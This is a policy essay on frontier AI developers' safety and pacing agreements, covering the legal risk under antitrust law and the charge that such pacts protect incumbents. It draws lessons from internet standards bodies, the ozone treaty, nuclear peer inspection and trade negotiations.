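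Some politicians welcomed the petition, including Congressman Gottheimer (2026), who supported it and called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. On 12 September Amodei published his plan for pacing, and Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis responded favourably in public the same day. Trump rejected the calls for regulation. When he signed the Accord, he promised not to stifle AI, which he described as a race with China with no second place. The United States and China had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump told reporters that he didn't want to cooperate much more than that because America was ahead. The petition had asked for an international effort, but the Accord that followed was an American agreement about each company's internal controls.

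### When rivals may not agree

In the United States, the Sherman Act's rule against collusion doesn't cover a delay that a company decides on alone, but the same delay can be illegal if rivals agree to it. Two rivals that promise each other to delay have agreed to limit what their customers can buy, much as a cartel agrees to limit production. Courts can infer an agreement without a signed contract, from similar behaviour together with other evidence, such as conduct that would have made no sense for a company acting alone.

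Good intentions are a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument because a company can't defend a restriction on competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Much of the case for letting AI developers agree on the pace of development relies on that kind of claim.

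On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their allegations that the companies' leaders agreed to slow development when they publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals, and that slower progress would make subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

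Their complaint also quotes the petition's statement that companies are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This could be awkward for the defendants, because if slowing down alone is against a company's interests, a company that slows down looks more as if it had an understanding with its rivals. But public support for an idea falls well short of a promise to act on it, and the companies can reply that they had their own reasons for slowing down. OpenAI delayed training after a failure of its own security, and on the day of the Accord Altman described pacing as something OpenAI was doing so that it could make confident claims about safety.

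Several routes would reduce the legal risk:

- **A waiver for safety talks.** Amodei asked the government to mediate discussions between developers, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. This could cover test methods and reports of incidents. It wouldn't necessarily cover a joint decision to train more slowly.
- **Joint research.** An existing federal law reduces the damages that companies can face over research ventures they have registered with the government. It suits shared safety tests but doesn't protect a promise to limit members' other research.
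- **Joint requests to government.** The law protects companies that lobby together for new rules, even if the rules would restrict competition. If the government then sets a common limit, developers can obey it without agreeing on anything among themselves.

Altman said developers didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to start giving the public more confidence. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would exempt the most powerful companies in history from antitrust law, because they could use an exemption to collude and stifle competition.

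A pacing agreement carries the most legal risk when it covers every developer, because that is when it looks most like a cartel. If only two of six rivals agree to slow down, their customers can switch to the other four, but if all six agree, customers have no alternative. Yet an agreement among all six would also do the most for safety. The Accord largely avoids this problem because each company runs its own controls at its own pace. Only the regular meetings about standards require rivals to talk to each other.

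### Do pacts protect the companies that write them?

Hawley's worry is a version of a common charge, that large developers use safety agreements to protect their position. They could agree to slow down while they are ahead, choose standards that their own models already meet, or support requirements that cost smaller rivals a larger share of their revenue. If audits and reports cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02% of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half.

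A White House meeting in August 2026 gave the charge some support. The government had been restricting and delaying new models with few published rules, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration doesn't plan to publish the framework, including which models it covers and where the thresholds are. Smaller labs were unhappy about this. Labs can't plan for thresholds they haven't seen, while the companies at the meeting knew what they had agreed to. There may be good security reasons to keep some test details secret, but they seem weaker for the list of covered models.

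The charge fits the other pacts less well. The EU's drafters put their heaviest demands on the few companies with the most advanced models, adjusted some demands to a developer's size, and followed the Act in exempting some open-source models from certain duties. The Accord burdens its signers and imposes nothing on other companies. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest technology companies in the world, didn't join, which would be odd if it gave large companies valuable protection from smaller competitors. Trump made the opposite complaint about the developers' calls for regulation, saying that strong rules would bankrupt the companies asking for them.

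A requirement can also improve safety while favoring incumbents. Strong protection for model weights is expensive, but a start-up that can't afford it is dangerous if its models are powerful enough. Exempting small companies solves this only if they can't train dangerous models. Subsidizing their security would address both concerns, as would a threshold based on what a model can do rather than who built it.

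### What five pacts can show

The EU Code had the most participants in its drafting and produced the most detailed text, while the Accord had only six signers and took about a week to write. The two pacts also differed in other ways that could explain these results. The Code was backed by a law, had a staff to organise the work, and was meant to explain how to comply with that law. The Accord was a page of principles that a friendly government wanted quickly. Neither result should therefore be credited to the number of participants. With five cases and at least as many important differences between them, no comparison can isolate the effect of size or variety. The sample is also selective, because talks that collapsed before anyone signed left no pact to include in the table.

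Following the same developer from one pact to the next is somewhat more informative.

| Developer | White House 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul 2024 | EU Code 2025 | Accord 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | Yes | In part | Yes |
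| Mistral | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhipu | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The three companies that joined every pact and code all keep their best models closed. That fits the theory that developers with similar interests agree more easily, but governments also wanted these three to sign more than any others, and not every company was invited to every pact. Meta signed three agreements that let it choose its own methods, refused the detailed one backed by legal duties, and then wrote another like the first three. The content of the agreements seems to explain Meta's choices better than the number of other companies involved. Amazon's and Microsoft's choices are harder to explain, since they accepted the more demanding European text but stayed out of the lighter American one.

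The cases do rule out some strong claims. A process with a thousand participants can finish, at least when a few people write the text and nobody has a veto. Developers of open and closed models can sign the same detailed code. A small group of companies, all in one country, can still lack two of that country's largest developers.

There is much less evidence on whether developers comply. The best available is a score of what companies chose to disclose about promises they made in 2023, and nobody has tested any of these pacts by asking a developer to give up a large profit. The Accord's deadlines will allow a fairer comparison than any so far, because six companies with different business models have agreed to do the same tasks by the same dates. By February 2027, outsiders should be able to see which of them hired an auditor and published a plan, though not whether the auditor found anything.

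## The record of standards bodies, treaties and self-regulation in other fields

The oldest AI pact dates from 2023, so nobody yet knows how well such agreements last. Other fields have longer records. Internet engineers, chemical companies, nuclear plant owners and trading nations have had to agree on rules that affected them unequally, in groups ranging from a few companies to more than 150 countries.

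### Commercial conflict on internet committees

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards that computers use to exchange data. Its working groups argue mostly by email. A group adopts a proposal when its chair judges that it has "rough consensus", meaning that well over half of the active participants support it. As the internet became commercial, the share of participants who worked for private companies rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% in 2001.

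Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, tested whether this change slowed agreement. He followed 2,601 proposals that 249 working groups considered between 1993 and 2003. For each proposal he calculated a "suit-to-beard ratio", the percentage of email domains ending in .com or .net on the group's mailing list in the previous year. A higher ratio suggests that more participants had products to protect.

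Commercial groups might also be slow for other reasons, such as harder technical problems or too many members. To allow for this, Simcoe used a second kind of IETF document, which offers advice or describes an experiment. These documents go through the same steps as standards, often in the same group, but the IETF doesn't endorse them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. Fights over money should therefore slow mainly the standards, while a group's size or poor management should slow both kinds of document.

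In the study's 2010 manuscript, Simcoe estimated that each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, beyond any effect on the other documents. By that estimate, the 30-point rise over the period added nearly eight months, while the average standard took 774 days. The estimate falls to 5.4 days when he compares only documents from the same working group. It rises to 12.3 days, with a much wider margin of error, when he allows for authors moving disputed proposals out of the standards process.

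The comparison removes any delay that a large group causes for all its documents. Simcoe also adjusted for how many proposals each group was handling and how much email it had exchanged. But he didn't estimate the effect of an extra member, and if large groups are slow only on contested documents, his figure may still include some delay caused by group size.

In Simcoe's theoretical model, each committee member has its own proposal, only one can win, and all members must accept the winner. As members join, each has a smaller chance of winning by holding out, so in a very large committee the wasteful part of the delay disappears. But Simcoe notes that big committees usually consist of a few coalitions of similar strength. An extra closed AI lab would probably join an existing coalition, while a developer with a new paradigm might start another.

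Standards with an academic or non-profit author took about five months longer, again relative to the other documents, although this result is not statistically significant when Simcoe compares documents within the same group. He suggests that these authors have less to trade. A large company can give way on one standard in return for support on another, but a university team may care about only one. Independent experts could have the same difficulty in a body where AI companies bargain over several rules at once.

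Commercial participation slowed standards most for new applications. It had no measurable effect on standards for routing data, where engineers had settled the basic methods before the companies arrived. This is a reason to write AI standards before developers have products that depend on the outcome, though for many questions that is no longer possible. The delay may have improved the standards, since slower ones were later cited more, but important standards may be both more disputed and more cited.

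Companies comply with internet standards without an enforcer because a product that ignores them may not work with anyone else's. AI safety standards lack this large advantage, since an unsafe model can still work well with other software. The IETF also had few competitors, whereas *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a collection of more than 1,400 AI-related standards. A developer that loses an argument in one standards body can look for a friendlier one. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) considers letting a neutral party break deadlocks, a role similar to that of the independent chairs who wrote the EU Code.

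### Why DuPont supported a limit on its own product

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that once cooled most refrigerators and propelled many aerosols. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity, resisted most restrictions for the next decade, but in 1986 it publicly backed an international limit. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) credits the company with single-handedly breaking the industry's united front.

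Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain what DuPont stood to gain from a worldwide limit on CFCs. American restrictions on aerosols had left it with spare capacity, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont had identified possible replacements, but they would cost five to ten times as much, so few customers would buy them unless CFCs were limited worldwide. Customers could bear the higher price because the refrigerant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. DuPont also expected the United States to impose stricter rules on its own if there was no treaty.

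There were fewer than half a dozen major producers, and most could expect to profit from the replacements. Smaller producers, especially in developing countries, stood to lose. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that governments should look for such differences within an industry, because they allow alliances between "the green and the greedy". Diverse interests usually make agreement harder, but a company that gains from a rule can make it easier, particularly if the company is large and the others believe it can supply what the rule requires.

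DuPont remained a reluctant ally. The Greenpeace report *Du Pont* notes that the company campaigned against strong controls even after governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. On 4 March 1988, its chairman told senators that the science didn't justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a scientific panel found that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

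Variety also helped on the technical side. According to Falkner, 13 producers, later 17, shared the testing of replacements for toxicity while competing to manufacture them. DuPont expanded production of gases that did less damage to ozone, but its British rival ICI moved faster towards gases that did none. European governments then pressed for earlier limits on the kind DuPont was selling. Electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or found ways to avoid cleaning them, rather than wait for a new gas. This took away the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

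Few of these solutions were apparent when the negotiations began. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) cites case studies of American industries that had insisted there was no affordable alternative to CFCs. Many of these industries eliminated CFCs faster or more cheaply than anyone had predicted. A company may know its own costs best without knowing what a rival or a customer will invent once a rule is in place.

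### How nearly every country joined the ozone treaty

Under the original Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998. Later meetings changed this to a complete phase-out by the end of 1995 for developed countries and by 2010 for developing ones. A change to the timetable binds every member six months after a meeting adopts it. The rules allow members to adopt such changes by majority vote, so no country has a formal veto, although in practice they decide by consensus. Adding new chemicals requires a separate amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A committee of ten members handles most compliance problems before they reach the full meeting.

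Besides the restrictions on trade with non-members that Barrett discusses, an accounting rule gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join the treaty. The treaty defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 countries could no longer subtract exports to non-members. Suppose a country has a consumption limit of 50 tonnes, makes 60 and exports 15. Its consumption is 45 tonnes if the buyer is a member, but 60 tonnes, which breaches the limit, if the buyer is not.

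Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries received ten extra years to comply and money from a fund that richer countries paid for. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol. In 2009 it became the first environmental treaty that every country had ratified, according to NOAA, the US atmospheric agency.

It is hard to say how much each measure contributed. According to Brack, negotiators later disagreed about whether the trade restrictions were meant mainly to attract members or to stop factories from moving to non-members. *Trade, Emissions and Environmental Spillovers* (Abman, Lundberg and Szmurlo, 2022) found few rigorous studies of the treaty's causal effects. It also noted that the members had never suspended a country, despite evidence that China had increased its production of one banned CFC. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or affordable replacements for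 the banned chemicals may have made it unnecessary.

Frontier AI, like the CFC industry, has few suppliers, since only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. A UN workshop on CFCs, UNEP (1986), observed that enforcement costs less when there are fewer companies to regulate. But frontier models have no obvious replacement. If a developer could sell a safer kind of model that did the same work at a higher profit, it might campaign to restrict the old kind, as DuPont did with CFCs. For now, a developer that slows down mostly gives up sales.

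Compliance is also harder to observe for AI than for CFCs. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so scientists can measure the total and compare it with what countries report. A secret training run leaves no such atmospheric record. Anyone can also copy a model's published weights at almost no cost, whereas every tonne of CFC has to be manufactured. Advanced chips are more like CFCs, since few companies can make them and governments can restrict their export.

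### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* lists 27 members and attributes their support for INPO to a shared reputation. An accident at one plant would damage the reputation of every member, so they gave INPO enough authority to put pressure on any one of them.

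INPO evaluates each plant every two years. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes how INPO staff and experienced workers from other plants spend two weeks watching how a site operates. Ellis, a former chief executive of INPO, said in a presentation that this works because of blunt language, numerical grades, the involvement of members' chief executives and the effect of a grade on insurance rates. The grades are confidential, which presumably makes companies more willing to show inspectors their problems.

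Insurance also gives the companies a financial stake in each other's safety. Under a federal law, the owners of all American reactors share the cost of a very large accident at any one of them. Devanney, a critic of the federal regulator, argues that the owners effectively insure each other and that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance, which would make membership voluntary mainly in name.

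These ties change as a group grows. Suppose each owner has a 1% chance of an accident a year, and all owners split a cost of 100.

| | 5 owners | 27 owners |
|---|---|---|
| **Each owner's share of one accident** | 20 | 3.7 |
| **Each owner's expected cost per year** | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Gain to each from halving one neighbour's risk** | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| **Gain to each from halving everyone's risk** | 0.50 | 0.50 |

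In the larger group, an owner has little reason to monitor any one other owner, but a shared inspectorate is worth as much as before. Damage to reputation strengthens the case for an inspectorate. If each owner also loses 10 in public trust whenever any plant has an accident, the expected loss from this rises from 0.5 a year with five owners to 2.7 with 27, because more plants could have an accident. Olson's warning that members of large groups tend to leave others to pay still applies to funding the inspectorate, so it helps that an owner can't easily get insurance without joining.

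INPO works alongside a government regulator, which issues licences, inspects plants and fines companies that break its rules. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, found that INPO had no legal authority over the companies and that the industry had not intended it to replace the regulator. A company that ignores INPO's advice therefore still has to satisfy the regulator.

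After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered INPO as a model for offshore oil drilling. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that Ellis, who still ran INPO, and a former chairman credited self-regulation with transforming the industry's safety and performance. Both knew the organisation well but had reason to praise it. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the commission's co-chairman wanted any similar body for oil to supplement strong federal regulation.

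The claim is difficult to test because INPO inspected all the plants, so there are no similar American plants without inspection to compare them with. The regulator also tightened its own rules after the same accident, and operators were gaining experience throughout. INPO's grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the plants it criticised improved. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an advocacy group often critical of the industry, reviewed two decades of cases in which plants had a poor safety culture, with workers afraid to raise problems. It credits the regulator with making many of the owners fix that culture. Peer inspection evidently didn't prevent every such failure, though there might have been more without it.

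AI developers share a reputation too. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) warns that an "AI Three Mile Island" would harm the whole industry. He proposes that governments require catastrophe insurance in a way that encourages a few major developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. He doubts they would do so without government intervention. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, but the mechanism resembles the one that supports INPO.

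AI developers would find peer inspection harder to copy. Many electricity companies served separate regions when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, so a visiting engineer's employer was unlikely to take their customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic could learn things worth billions of dollars. Nuclear inspectors also knew roughly what a well-run reactor looked like and could count its faults and unplanned shutdowns, whereas nobody has an equally settled idea of a well-run AI laboratory. The similarity of the reactors made it easy for operators to judge one another, but it may also have given inspectors the same blind spots. Similarity among closed AI labs could do the same.

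### Trade talks that grew in every direction

Trade negotiations appear to be the clearest evidence that more participants slow agreement. Twenty-three countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1947. They and later members lowered tariffs in a series of negotiating rounds, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995. The table lists the dates and numbers from Moser and Rose's *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* alongside each round's main subjects.

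| Round | Participants | Months | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 1947 | 23 | 6 | Tariffs |
| Annecy, 1949 | 13 | 4 | Tariffs |
| Torquay, 1950–51 | 38 | 7 | Tariffs |
| Geneva II, 1955–56 | 26 | 16 | Tariffs |
| Dillon, 1960–62 | 26 | 22 | Tariffs |
| Kennedy, 1964–67 | 62 | 37 | Tariffs, rules against dumping |
| Tokyo, 1973–79 | 102 | 74 | Tariffs and other trade barriers |
| Uruguay, 1986–94 | 123 | 91 | All of these, plus services, patents, farming, settling disputes and creating the WTO |
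| Doha, from 2001 | 153 | Unfinished after 123 | Most of these, plus investment, competition and the environment |

Rounds with more countries didn't always take longer. Thirty-eight countries finished the Torquay round in seven months, while the next two rounds, with 26 countries each, took 16 and 22 months. After that, membership and the agenda grew together. A year into the Doha round, the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that the rapid arrival of new members had slowed decisions, but it also described the WTO as moving into new subjects. With only nine rounds, we can't separate the effect of more members from that of a larger agenda.

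The table also doesn't show how much each round achieved. The first round cut 45,000 tariffs, and the Uruguay Round created the WTO, with its own system for settling disputes. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* points out that the WTO probably demanded more of its members than GATT had, even though it began with about 100 members. Some of the extra years may have been needed to write a more ambitious agreement.

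Moser and Rose therefore studied smaller deals, using data on 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. Negotiations took 28 months on average. Their model estimates the rate at which ongoing negotiations finish. Doubling the number of countries lowers that rate by about 36%, and including countries from more than one region halves it. Neither adding services to a goods deal nor income differences between members had a measurable effect.

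This is better evidence that the number of participants matters, but it leaves much of the WTO's delay unexplained. If the same estimate applied to the global rounds and the chance of finishing stayed constant over time, going from 23 participants to 123 would roughly triple the expected duration, from 6 months to about 18. The Uruguay round took 91 months. This calculation is only a rough guide, because most regional deals involve far fewer participants than the global rounds. The study also includes only negotiations that ended in a signed agreement, so if large groups give up more often, it understates the harm from having more participants. The effect of the number of participants is no longer statistically significant when the model also accounts for whether the European Union, the United States or another trade bloc took part.

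The WTO's decision process probably made both kinds of growth a greater obstacle to agreement. Its members normally act by consensus, which gives each of them something close to a veto, and they negotiated the Uruguay and Doha rounds largely as single packages. A package lets a country accept a loss on farming in return for a gain on services, but it also lets a dispute about farming hold up everything else. Members never completed the Doha package, though they agreed separately on customs procedures in 2013 and on fishing subsidies in 2022.

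An agreement among frontier AI developers would need far fewer signatures than a WTO round, but its members might differ just as much. Broken promises would also be harder to notice and answer in kind than they are with tariffs. Exporters see and pay tariffs, so a country quickly notices when another breaks its promise and can raise its own tariffs in return. Delay would also do more harm, because the limits from earlier rounds stay in force when trade talks stall, whereas AI developers that fail to agree can go on training larger models. This strengthens the case for settling incident reporting or security first and leaving open weights and the pace of development for separate talks, even though developers would then have fewer concessions to trade.
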